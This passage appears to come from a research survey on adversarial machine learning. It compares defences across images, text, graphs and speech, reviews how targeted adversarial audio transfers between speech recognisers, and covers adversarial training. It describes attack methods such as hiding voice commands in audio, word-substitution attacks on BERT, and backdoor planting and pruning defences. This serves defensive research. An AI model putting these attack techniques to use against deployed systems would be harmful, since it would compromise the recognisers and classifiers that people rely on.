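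Supporters of general defences can reply that an attacker needs only a sentence that works, not the best one. A greedy attacker tries all 160 single-word replacements, keeps the most damaging one and repeats this with the remaining words. Even changing every word this way takes at most 1,680 tests. Xu and colleagues cite a proof by Lei and colleagues that, for certain text classifiers, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Attacks on text can also still use gradients, as HotFlip does to choose which letter to replace.

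This reply works better for attacks than for defences, because an attacker can stop at the first success. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change will alter the answer, so it has to cover all 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sentences. A greedy search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that none exists. If discreteness does prevent transfer, it should therefore hinder certificates more than attacks.

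### Measuring an unnoticeable change

Defining A(x) requires deciding which changes would go unnoticed. For images, researchers usually limit how much the pixels can change, since people can't see a small enough change. Sun and colleagues' other main reason for treating graphs separately is that graphs have no obvious limit of this kind. Hardly anyone looks at a graph with thousands of nodes, so "unnoticeable" can't just mean invisible.

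The simplest limit on a graph attack is the number of links it may change. Zügner and colleagues added two more conditions to theirs. The altered graph must keep roughly the same distribution of links per node, and no node may combine two features that never occur together in the original. Other researchers want to preserve the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the links, because these reflect how the whole graph is connected. Sun and colleagues also list measures based on shared neighbours.

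Such measures can rank the same changes differently. Removing the only link between two halves of a network changes just one link but cuts the network in two. Adding ten links inside a dense cluster may barely change the overall structure. Sun and colleagues complain that many attacks satisfy a single measure and that a defender could detect the changes with another. For graphs that change over time, they suggest basing the limit on the normal rate of change. An attacker could then alter more links in a busy social network than in a quiet one.

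Counting changes works no better for text, because inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, while replacing ten words with careful synonyms may preserve it. In an example from HotFlip, changing "mood" to "mooP" changes a classifier's label for a news story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". Any reader would see the typo but not be misled by it. The relevant limit for text often seems to be whether the meaning is preserved, and nobody has a formula for that.

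Sound can be measured on a physical scale, but Chen and colleagues object that the usual signal-to-noise ratio doesn't capture what people hear. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a tone's intensity has to rise about eightfold before the tone sounds twice as loud. The ear is also more sensitive to some frequencies than others, so one noise can be much more audible than another with the same energy.

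The choice between general and separate defences matters because a defence covers only the changes its designer planned for. Training a text classifier to withstand synonym substitutions doesn't specifically prepare it for typos, and a proof that covers up to five changed links in a graph doesn't cover six.

Images aren't as different here as the case for separate defences suggests. The stickers that fooled a stop-sign classifier far exceeded any small pixel budget, but a driver could easily take them for graffiti. The pixel limit is partly a convention among researchers. The lack of a measure also matters much less for backdoors because, as Gao and colleagues explain, attackers generally don't limit the size of a trigger. A trigger can be a pair of glasses, as long as nobody finds them odd. The lack of a measure is therefore a serious objection to moving adversarial training or certificates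 between data types, but a fairly weak one to moving backdoor defences.

### Dependence between graph nodes

An image classifier normally processes each image separately, but in a two-layer graph network with ten links per node, the output for one node can depend on up to 100 others. Xu and colleagues describe a version of Zügner's attack in which the attacker is not allowed to alter the target node directly.

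Many image defences assume there is one suspicious input to inspect. A detector that examines the target account would find nothing wrong, because the changes are elsewhere in the graph. A defence that cleans inputs would have to edit the links of other accounts, which would alter their classifications too. It is also unclear how to apply STRIP-ViTA, because the defender could perturb the target's features, its links or its whole neighbourhood, and each choice tests for something different.

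Most work on classifying nodes is transductive, which means the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training, so the defender also can't assume that the model learned from clean data.

In principle, this means adversarial training requires much more computation. To know exactly how much damage an altered graph does, the defender would have to train a new model on it, and there are 5.5 × 10³⁰ such graphs in the Cora example. Zügner and colleagues avoided this retraining in their attack by using a simplified surrogate trained once on the clean graph. A defender could do the same, but would then be preparing for an approximation of the attack.

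The dependence argument is strong for the graph tasks that researchers have studied most, but it doesn't apply to all of them. When a model classifies whole molecules, each graph is a separate example, much like a picture. Sun and colleagues also point out that inductive tasks, in which the model receives new examples only after training, are common in practice, as when one company trains a model on a public social network and another applies it to private data.

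### Signal processing and decoding in speech

Abdullah and colleagues first distinguish speech from images by the input to the network. Image classifiers mostly work directly on pixels, whereas speech recognisers have often relied on features that engineers designed to imitate human hearing.

The usual method measures the frequencies in each short frame of a recording, then regroups them on the mel scale, which follows how people perceive pitch. A common formula is m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. On this scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 hertz is wider than the range from 4,000 to 8,000. The method then takes logarithms, breaks the result into simple wave-like components and discards those that carry little information.

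Since this process loses information, different sounds can produce the same features. An attacker can therefore construct a sound that people hear as noise but that has nearly the same features as a spoken command. These attacks, which Abdullah and colleagues call signal processing attacks, depend less on the particular model than gradient attacks do and need fewer queries.

This is the most direct challenge to the general view. If two sounds have identical features, the network receives identical inputs and has to give identical answers, and no change to its weights, activations or outputs can separate them. General defences can't tell such sounds apart because they never touch the raw input, which their supporters count as an advantage. Although Chen and colleagues stress the similarities between speech and images, they accept this limitation and write that adversarial training can't effectively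 stop attacks on the microphone or the pre-processing.

Fixed features have proved a weaker obstacle to gradient attacks. *Did you hear that?* (2018) lists computing gradients back through the feature extraction as a hurdle for white-box attacks on speech, but Carlini and Wagner overcame it the same year. Some recognisers also have no fixed stage. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) describes a family of models, including Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, that feed raw audio straight into learned layers. A defence inside such a model can in principle learn to distinguish sounds that the older features merge.

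Recurrent networks create another difficulty, because an attacker has to compute gradients back through every time step. A five-second recording has 250 steps at 50 frames per second. If the gradient shrinks by 10% at each step, only about 4 parts in a trillion remain. If it grows by 10% at each step, it ends up about 20 billion times larger. Real networks are not this regular, but Abdullah and colleagues cite vanishing and exploding gradients as a reason why attacks on speech are harder to optimise. The transformers in newer recognisers process the frames together, which removes this chain of steps.

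The output also differs. Many speech recognisers use beam search, which keeps several promising transcripts and extends them step by step. Beam search has no useful gradient, so attackers need a substitute for it. The difficulty of an attack also depends on the target phrase. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that "lock" is easier to turn into "clock" than into "open".

Defences that rely on class probabilities face a related problem in transcription, because there is no short list of possible transcripts. Before using STRIP-ViTA on a transcription system, a defender would have to decide when two transcripts count as the same answer. Gao and colleagues avoided this question by testing audio models that classify short spoken commands. Yu and colleagues also used spoken commands in their audio experiments, so the case for general defences has more support for classifying sounds than for transcribing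 speech.

Chen and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that attacks on audio may take far more computation than attacks on images. They compare the 8,000 samples in a second of audio with the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers, as many as nearly 19 seconds of audio at their sampling rate.

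### Conditions that coincide with data type

Several of these arguments depend on something other than the data type. Only some graph tasks involve dependence between nodes, and only some speech recognisers use fixed features. STRIP-ViTA's entropy score also depends on the number of classes. With the 2 labels of a film-review dataset, the entropy of one copy can't exceed 1 bit, but with the 43 classes of a traffic-sign dataset it can reach 5.4 bits. A text model could therefore give the detector a narrower range of entropy scores only because its task has fewer classes.

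The conditional view is a generalisation from such cases. When researchers move from images to another data type, they usually also change the architecture, the training and the task. If a defence then fails, they can easily blame the data type when one of the other changes caused the failure.

Yu and colleagues provide the clearest case involving a defence. They describe two pruning methods as independent of data type and easy to adapt, but the methods failed on text. They explained that both methods work on batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations using statistics from groups of examples. Their image model, a ResNet, has these layers, but their text model, BERT, doesn't. Many image transformers also lack them, and a convolutional text classifier could include them. If the explanation is right, the methods in this form should fail on those image transformers and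 might work on that text classifier.

Pre-training may play a similar role in whether adversarial examples transfer between speech models. In self-supervised pre-training, a model learns from unlabelled recordings, for instance by predicting masked parts, before it learns to transcribe. Olivier and colleagues argue that an example aimed at a chosen phrase transfers only if the two models have learned overlapping features, and that this pre-training encourages the overlap. In their tests, pre-training was necessary for such transfer but not sufficient. Chen and colleagues attribute poor transfer to examples that contain only weak features of the target phrase, and they too deny that it is inherent in speech.

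In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta and colleagues suggest that whether an attack transfers depends on where it acts. If two networks always give the same answer to the same input but arrange their internal representations differently, an altered input must fool both or neither. A change made inside the first network, however, will generally mean something else inside the second. They suggest that an image classifier treats an image as the data itself, while in many models that combine vision and language, an adapter converts the image into vectors for a language model. Altering the image is then more like tampering with the language model's internal representations. They therefore expect adversarial images to transfer well between image classifiers but poorly between these vision-language models, even though the data type is the same.

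The last two arguments are about example transfer, so they support the conditional view of defences only by analogy. Also, after any failure, somebody can find a condition to blame, so researchers can test the view only if they name the condition in advance and vary it separately from the data type. Even if the view is right, data type may remain a useful rule of thumb. For example, a company that runs BERT can't use a defence that needs batch normalisation, whatever the underlying reason.

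### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same defence. STRIP-ViTA needs one kind of perturbation for pictures and another for text. A reader who regards the entropy test as the defence will say that it transferred, but one who regards the perturbation as the hard part will say that Gao and colleagues built several defences on one principle. The practical questions are how much new design work a defence needs when it is applied to another type of data, and how much protection it loses. The three views imply different answers to both.

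| Question | General view | Separate view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do defences that act on weights or outputs keep working on a new data type? | Yes, after adjusting settings such as thresholds | Often not, because they miss attacks specific to that data type | Yes, if the new model and task have the features the defence relies on |
| Does training on altered word vectors protect against real word changes? | Largely, because the network sees only vectors | Poorly, because the altered vectors match no real text | It depends on how well the altered vectors cover real substitutions |
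| Can certificates for images extend to text and graphs? | Yes, with a new distance in the same proof | Only with new proofs for discrete changes, and with limits that remain disputed | Yes, where the allowed changes are simple enough to define and bound |
| Is speech still a special case if the model takes raw audio and only classifies commands? | No, and the differences were small to begin with | Yes, because sound and human hearing still differ from pixels and sight | Mostly not, because the main obstacles have gone |
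| Do two models for the same data type respond alike to a defence? | Yes | Yes | Not if their architecture or training differs in a relevant way |

The last question is the most useful for testing the conditional view, because the other two views agree on it. Researchers could run one of the pruning defences on an image model and a text model with batch normalisation, and on one of each without it. They would need to plant comparable backdoors in all four models and attack the defended models equally hard. Success on all four would favour the general view, and success only on the two image models would favour the separate view. Success only on the two models with batch normalisation would favour the conditional view, because the result would depend on batch normalisation and not on the data type.

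## Do adversarial examples pass between speech models as they do between image models?

Attacks through a surrogate depend on transfer, meaning that adversarial examples made for the surrogate also fool the target model. In vision, the attacker can train a surrogate classifier by submitting pictures to the target and copying its answers. Chen and colleagues cite image studies in which a few hundred queries were enough to train the surrogate. The two classifiers can have different architectures and training data. One explanation for transfer, according to Abdullah and colleagues, is that every model misclassifies a large region of possible inputs, so the regions of any two models tend to overlap.

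Whether adversarial examples also transfer between speech recognisers depends partly on whether the attack is targeted, meaning the second recogniser must output the attacker's chosen phrase, or untargeted, meaning any mistake counts. The original dispute was about targeted examples, and results for untargeted ones look quite different.

### Nine copies of one recogniser

Abdullah and colleagues tried to make transfer as easy as possible. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values. They picked 98 test recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to alter these recordings so that one copy would output any of 11 phrases, such as "open the door" or "transfer money to my account". They kept versions with both faint and louder alterations,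 because a model usually outputs the chosen phrase with more confidence when the alteration is louder, which might help the recording transfer.

The attack produced 17,243 examples that worked on the copy used to make them. None of them made another copy output the chosen phrase or even include it among its ten most probable transcripts. Abdullah and colleagues then trained copies that also shared the random seed, and still no examples transferred. They attribute this to graphics processors, which don't carry out the calculations identically in every training run, so two runs with the same seed still produce different models.

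They repeated the experiment with projected gradient descent to check that Carlini and Wagner's attack hadn't caused the earlier failure to transfer. Carlini and Wagner's attack tends to stop as soon as the phrase appears, whereas projected gradient descent can continue until the model's confidence is very high. They made 239,968 examples for nine phrases, and again none transferred.

Some adversarial examples did transfer when the target was almost the same as the correct transcript. For "Mary had a little lamb", the model's second choice might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When Abdullah and colleagues targeted the second choice, 6.5% of the faint examples and 40% of the louder ones transferred. For the third choice, the figures were 3% and 31%.

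The experiment was smaller than its totals suggest. With 98 recordings and 11 phrases, the first experiment had at most 1,078 combinations, and many of the examples were successive versions from the same run. Zero successes in about a thousand combinations is still strong evidence about DeepSpeech, but it is much weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that the difficulty comes from an inherent property of speech recognisers, because the tests covered only one architecture.

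### Louder examples with stronger features

In their 2021 reply, Chen and colleagues tested their idea that weak features of the target phrase were the cause. They used the same gradient method on an early version of DeepSpeech but simulated random noise during the optimisation, so that only features strong enough to survive it would help. They hid ten everyday commands in two-second clips of a song and played the results to two later versions of DeepSpeech and to Microsoft's commercial recogniser.

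Adversarial examples for five of the ten commands transferred to at least one other system. For "where is my car", 140 of 141 examples worked on both later versions of DeepSpeech and 120 worked on Microsoft's API. For "turn off the light", none of the 92 examples worked on either version of DeepSpeech, but 87 worked on Microsoft's API. Some examples for the other five commands were transcribed only in part. For instance, "call nine one one" became "one one".

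The examples for "turn off the light" failed on closely related models but worked on an unrelated commercial system, which is good evidence that similarity between models isn't what matters most for transfer. Chen and colleagues also compared the timing of the letters in their examples with that in synthetic speech. In longer clips, the attack could fit "weather" into about 120 milliseconds, too short for anyone to say the word. They suggest that features this unnatural work on one recogniser but not another.

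However, their test was easier to pass, because they counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the top ten transcripts from DeepSpeech or the top five from Microsoft. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues had also checked the top ten and found nothing. The loudness of the noise probably matters more. Chen and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios between about 4 and 12 decibels, so the song had only 2 to 16 times the energy of the noise. At 30 decibels, a common level in later work, the ratio is 1,000. If an attacker is allowed to add enough sound, the recording eventually contains an intelligible command, which every recogniser would be expected to transcribe. Chen and colleagues also used only one clip for each phrase, so the 141 examples are again versions of one attack.

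The two studies are compatible because faint targeted examples didn't transfer between copies of DeepSpeech, while louder examples with stronger features sometimes transferred to other systems.

### Which parts of a recogniser block transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to find out why transfer fails by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. On DeepSpeech the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they switched to a tiny recogniser with about 250,000 parameters that transcribed the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies in the same way and measured how often a targeted adversarial example made on one copy worked on the others.

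| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits replace the recordings | 19% |
| Learned layers replace the hand-designed sound features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording replaces a sequence of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
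| Four spoken numbers instead of one | 4% |

The second row shows that transfer was rarer with pictures than with sound. This isn't a fair test of image classifiers, because Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues flattened each picture into a single sequence of numbers and passed it through features designed for speech. The comparison still suggests that a sound input isn't enough to prevent transfer.

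Changing the form of the output produced both the largest rise and the largest fall in the transfer rate. When the output was a single label, as in ordinary image classification, nearly every example transferred. When it was four numbers, the rate fell to 4%. This is close to the 3% expected if each number has an independent 42% chance of transferring. A real recogniser has a far larger vocabulary and longer sentences, so transfer should be rarer still.

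Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues concluded that practical recognisers would remain resistant to targeted transfer because they need long outputs and large vocabularies. Later in 2022, Abdullah co-wrote a paper that reported an important exception.

### Self-supervised models

By 2022, speech recognition had moved on from DeepSpeech to newer models that used transformers and self-supervised pre-training. Olivier and Raj (2022) complained in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* that most attack studies still used the same few older models.

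Olivier and colleagues tested whether targeted examples transfer between these newer models. They took 85 recordings of three to seven seconds from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and gave each a real sentence of similar length as its target, such as "What can this mean she said to herself". They optimised the noise against two surrogates together, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and used a third model to decide which version to keep. During optimisation they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, on the surrogates to avoid noise that depends on the quirks of one network. Without dropout, the attack worked faster on the surrogates but no longer transferred. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 30 decibels.

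They then tried the same 85 examples on 12 other models. They scored targeted attacks by comparing the output with the attacker's sentence, so a score of 81% means that roughly 81% of the target words came out correctly, not that 81% of the sentences came out whole. They scored untargeted attacks by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken, and capped it at 100%.

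| Pre-training of the attacked model | Models | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on LibriSpeech or the related Libri-Light | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, on a different collection or a wider mixture | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The results in the first row clearly differ from the earlier ones. These models differed from the surrogates in size, and some in training method, yet they output at least half of the attacker's words. One model in the second row was trained on Libri-Light and two other collections, so sharing some training data wasn't enough for a high score.

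Part of the success came from a separate language model, meant to improve accuracy, that the self-supervised models in the first row used. It favours likely word sequences, and the attacker's targets were ordinary English sentences. When Olivier and colleagues removed the language model, targeted success on these six models fell to between 40% and 64%.

With more noise, at 22 decibels, targeted success rose on most of the self-supervised models but fell to between 1% and 4% on the four models without self-supervised pre-training. This noise is still much fainter than in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, so the result doesn't rule out transfer with very loud examples.

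### Testing the role of pre-training

The 12 models differed in many ways, so Olivier and colleagues also compared versions of Wav2Vec2 that shared the same basic design but had 60,000 hours, 960 hours or no self-supervised pre-training. They used a simpler attack with one surrogate and scored it by characters, because the share of correct words was often zero. Two unrelated sentences match on about 15–20% of characters by this measure, so they counted only scores above 20% as partial success.

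Adversarial examples made on well-trained surrogates scored 25–47% on models pre-trained separately, but only 7–11% on models without pre-training. Examples made on surrogates without pre-training scored 2–4% on pre-trained models. When the two models without pre-training were tested on each other's examples, the scores were 19% and 23%, hardly better than for unrelated sentences.

The models without pre-training were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9% and 11%, which might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers added pre-trained models trained to transcribe on only one or ten hours of labelled speech. These were no more accurate than the models without pre-training, and one was much less accurate, but examples from the larger pre-trained surrogates still scored 37–43% on them. Low accuracy therefore doesn't protect a pre-trained model, but it does seem to make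 a model a poor surrogate, since examples made on these two scored only 3–13% on the larger models.

This is good evidence that pre-training makes transfer easier, but the effect in the controlled comparison was modest. The attack produced at most 11% of the target words between well-trained Wav2Vec2 models with separate pre-training, and none in some pairs. The much higher scores in the main experiment also depended on a longer optimisation and better surrogates, of which HuBERT was by far the best on its own.

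Olivier and colleagues explain transfer by overlapping features, and their explanation relies on the redundancy of speech. People can understand speech after a filter has removed most of its frequencies, so two recognisers trained only to transcribe could rely on different parts of the sound and both do well. Pre-trained models should differ less in this way, because predicting the recording itself takes a fuller set of features. They present this as a hypothesis and did not measure the overlap directly.

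### Testing the number of possible targets

If attacks transfer because models share features, those with more precise targets should transfer less easily for any data type, because the attacker has to control more features at once. There are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words, while CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has ten classes. To test this explanation, Olivier and colleagues made the target of an image attack more precise and the target of a speech attack less precise.

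In the image experiment, adversarial examples were made by attacking one CIFAR-10 classifier and then tested on a larger one from the same family. The attacker chose which k classes the classifier should rank as most probable, and in what order, rather than only the top class. With k = 3, for example, an altered picture of an aeroplane might have to produce "car", then "bird", then "frog". Ranking three classes gives 720 possible targets instead of 10, and ranking all ten gives about 3.6 million.

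On the surrogate, the attack matched more than 95% of the chosen positions however many classes the attacker specified. On the second classifier, it matched just over 30% with one class, and the figure fell towards 10%, the level of random guessing, as the attacker specified more. The score is an average over positions, so it fell because each position became harder to control, not simply because the attack had to succeed at several at once.

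Part of the fall may have a cause unrelated to the number of targets. Two classifiers may agree on the most likely class and still rank the unlikely ones differently, which could make the lower positions fragile. Even the ordinary attack transferred only about a third of the time, and targeted attacks do not always transfer between image models either.

The researchers trained five small speech recognisers from scratch with different random seeds. The attack only had to make a recogniser add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of the adversarial examples transferred from one recogniser to another, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 11% to 28%. None of the recognisers had self-supervised pre-training, so transfer doesn't require it when the target is this simple.

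This test used recognisers other than DeepSpeech, so it isn't a controlled comparison with Abdullah and colleagues' rate of 0%. But the results fit the earlier finding that nearly all examples transfer when a speech model gives a single label. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that sound itself blocks transfer. The precision of the target is a much better explanation, which supports the conditional view, at least for adversarial examples.

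### Whisper and other current recognisers

Recent work has focused on untargeted attacks, which transfer most clearly from a public model to fine-tuned versions of it. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four public recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They used each original model to compute faint noise, at 27 decibels or more, then attacked the fine-tuned version with it without first querying that version. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. For the Polish version of Whisper's large "turbo" model, it rose from 9.6% to 68.4%. The attack remained effective against models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of data.

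Abdullah and colleagues studied a different situation, in which they trained copies of DeepSpeech separately with the same recipe. A fine-tuned model starts with the public model's parameters and keeps much of what that model learned. The goal here was also easier, because any mistake counted as a success. The situation is still realistic, since many organisations adapt a public recogniser instead of training their own.

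Transfer between unrelated recognisers is less reliable. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on live speech that uses a language model to predict the rest of a sentence from its start, then adds noise to the next three seconds. Noise prepared for Wav2Vec2 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to 11% on average, and noise prepared for HuBERT raised Wav2Vec2's to 8%. On Whisper-small, four versions of the attack all left the error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%.

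Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's architecture. Its input is a chart of frequencies instead of raw sound, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to repair a damaged passage. But Whisper also learned from 680,000 hours of labelled speech instead of through self-supervised pre-training, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The attack was also fairly weak, with word error rates of only 11–36% even on Wav2Vec2, the model it was designed for. A stronger attack that altered the whole recording might have affected Whisper more. In the 2022 experiment, the four models without self-supervised pre-training made many mistakes on transferred examples, although they rarely produced the attacker's chosen words.

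Transfer in the opposite direction has been more successful. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Whisper-small as the surrogate, changed higher-level features of the speech and rebuilt the sound from them. The rebuilt speech raised word error rates to about 40% on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 and to 53% on Whisper-large. Most ordinary noise attacks prepared on the same surrogate had little effect on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Attacks can therefore transfer despite the difference in architecture, though rebuilt speech is hard to compare with a limited amount of added noise.

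These findings also fit Chen and colleagues' early suspicion that an attack's features affect whether it transfers. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) improved transfer across three modern recognisers by tying the noise to basic sound features that speech models learn. An attack is more likely to transfer if it changes something that many models use.

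*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) examined models that remove background noise from speech. Attacks too faint for people to hear generally failed to transfer between architectures, and even between three versions of the same model, Demucs. Attacks optimised against two versions slightly reduced the quality of the third version's output but left the speech intelligible.

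Whether adversarial examples transfer between speech recognisers depends mainly on the attacker's goal and on how closely the models are related. Untargeted examples can transfer well, especially from a public model to one fine-tuned from it. Faint targeted examples can transfer between self-supervised models, often with some of the words wrong, but none transferred between separately trained copies of DeepSpeech. The studies by Nafez, Xie and Liao and their colleagues measured errors in general, so they don't settle whether an attacker can use a surrogate to make a Whisper-type model output a chosen sentence.

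An organisation that fine-tunes a public speech recogniser gains little protection from keeping the new parameters secret if an attacker only wants to ruin the transcripts. It has good reason to consider defences that image researchers developed against transferred examples, including adversarial training.

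## Does adversarial training work outside images?

Adversarial training teaches a model to respond correctly to inputs altered to fool it. The trainer must decide which changes an attacker might make and quickly find the most damaging one. Both steps are fairly easy with pixels and much harder with words, graph links and sound.

### The formula and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the defence into a single formula:

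minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one of those changes, and E is the average over all examples. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered examples it produces. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no change in S can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses.

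When adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reaches a picture of a frog, the trainer first shifts each pixel by a random amount of up to 8 brightness steps. The attack then computes the gradient for the pixels, moves each pixel 2 steps in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that is more than 8 steps from its original value back to that limit. After seven rounds, the network may well classify the frog as a deer. The trainer then computes the gradient for the network's parameters, using the altered picture and the correct label "frog", and updates the parameters. Because the update changes the network, the trainer has to compute a new attack the next time the frog comes up. With seven gradients for the attack and one for the update, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

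Danskin's theorem guarantees that an update based on one altered picture will reduce the loss on the worst possible one, if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but in practice the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. It ended at many different altered pictures with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient attacks won't find much worse ones. They observed this for images, and the formula doesn't guarantee it for other data types.

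The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained copy of the network reduced accuracy only to 86.0%. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single-step attack instead, the network resisted that attack but had no robustness to the multi-step one at this budget.

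### The cost in accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on a smaller network. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0% to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 79.6%. Mixing unaltered images into the training recovered about five points of accuracy on unaltered images but lost about four on attacked ones.

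"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" argues that the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) may be unavoidable, and proves that it is in a simple example. Suppose every input belongs to class +1 or −1. One feature matches the class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are almost pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. The average of these weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class makes that sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, while any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

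Other researchers dispute what this proves. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker here doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. If the strong feature already points to the wrong class and the attacker changes the weak ones to match, the result looks like a typical member of that class, so the classifier's new answer is arguably right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that pictures from different classes are rarely close together in standard test sets, and concludes that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. On this view, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and the trade-off comes from current training methods.

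Tsipras and colleagues also found an exception in which adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on the handwritten digits of MNIST. In such cases, the altered pictures act as extra training data.

### Text: altered vectors and real words

In text, adversarial training began as a way to improve accuracy. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, altered the vectors that represent words, known as embeddings, with a single gradient step:

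r = ε g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss for all the word vectors in the text and ε is the size of the change. They also fixed the scale of the vectors, because otherwise the model could make them so large that the change no longer mattered.

Adversarial training cut the error rate on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random changes to the word vectors reduced it only to 7.20%. A variant called virtual adversarial training trains the model to give the same answer before and after a change to the vectors, so it needs no labels. With unlabelled reviews added, its error rate was 5.91%. In the model's word vectors, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good" before adversarial training, probably because the two appear in similar sentences, and the 19th-closest afterwards.

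Miyato and colleagues wrote that they did not intend this as a defence, since the altered vectors match no real words and an attacker presumably can't access them. They tested no attacks. The error rate also fell slightly, from 0.90% to 0.79%, on a dataset with 560,000 labelled training texts, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain why accuracy rose on text and fell on images.

*FreeLB* (2019) also alters word vectors, using more gradient steps, again to improve accuracy. One reason to alter vectors instead of words is that it's hard to replace words automatically without sometimes changing the correct label.

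In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial training also protects against actual changes to words. They trained the language model BERT in different ways to sort AG News stories by topic, then attacked 1,000 of the stories. The attacks included TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms, and BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to generate replacements.

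| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| On successful word attacks, added to the data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% |
| FreeLB, with its usual small limit | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB, with the limit removed | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% |

The gains carried over to real words, and removing the limit brought a large improvement against TextFooler without reducing ordinary accuracy. It didn't help against BERT-Attack on news stories, but on IMDB it helped against both attacks. The search could still only cover a limited distance, because it took 30 steps of fixed size.

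Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They compared training on altered vectors with training on real word substitutions, again using BERT but on film reviews. On IMDB, four word-level attacks had an average success rate of 63.8% against the ordinary model and 66.2% against the better of the two models trained on altered vectors. Against models trained on word substitutions, the average was between 49% and 60%. These models were slightly less accurate on IMDB and took about 25 hours to train, compared with 79 minutes for the ordinary model and a little over two and a half hours for training on altered vectors.

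The size of the change allowed to word vectors probably explains much of the disagreement. Altinisik and colleagues limited it to 0.003. When Li and colleagues used a similar method, accuracy under TextFooler was only 21.8% with a limit of 0.01, hardly better than with ordinary training, but 43.6% with a limit of 0.1. A very small region around a word's vector is unlikely to include the vectors of its synonyms, so the model gets little training on the substitutions an attacker will make. This supports the view that altered vectors protect a model only if they cover real substitutions.

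Training on actual words avoids that problem, but the trainer has to guess which substitutions the attacker will use. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) defines a word's synonyms as all words whose vectors are within 0.5 of its own, after an adjustment that helps to keep antonyms out. An attacker can use a different list. Li and colleagues tested DNE, a defence that trains on mixtures of a word's vector and those of its synonyms. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 44.9% when DNE used the attacker's synonym list and 28.7% when it used another.

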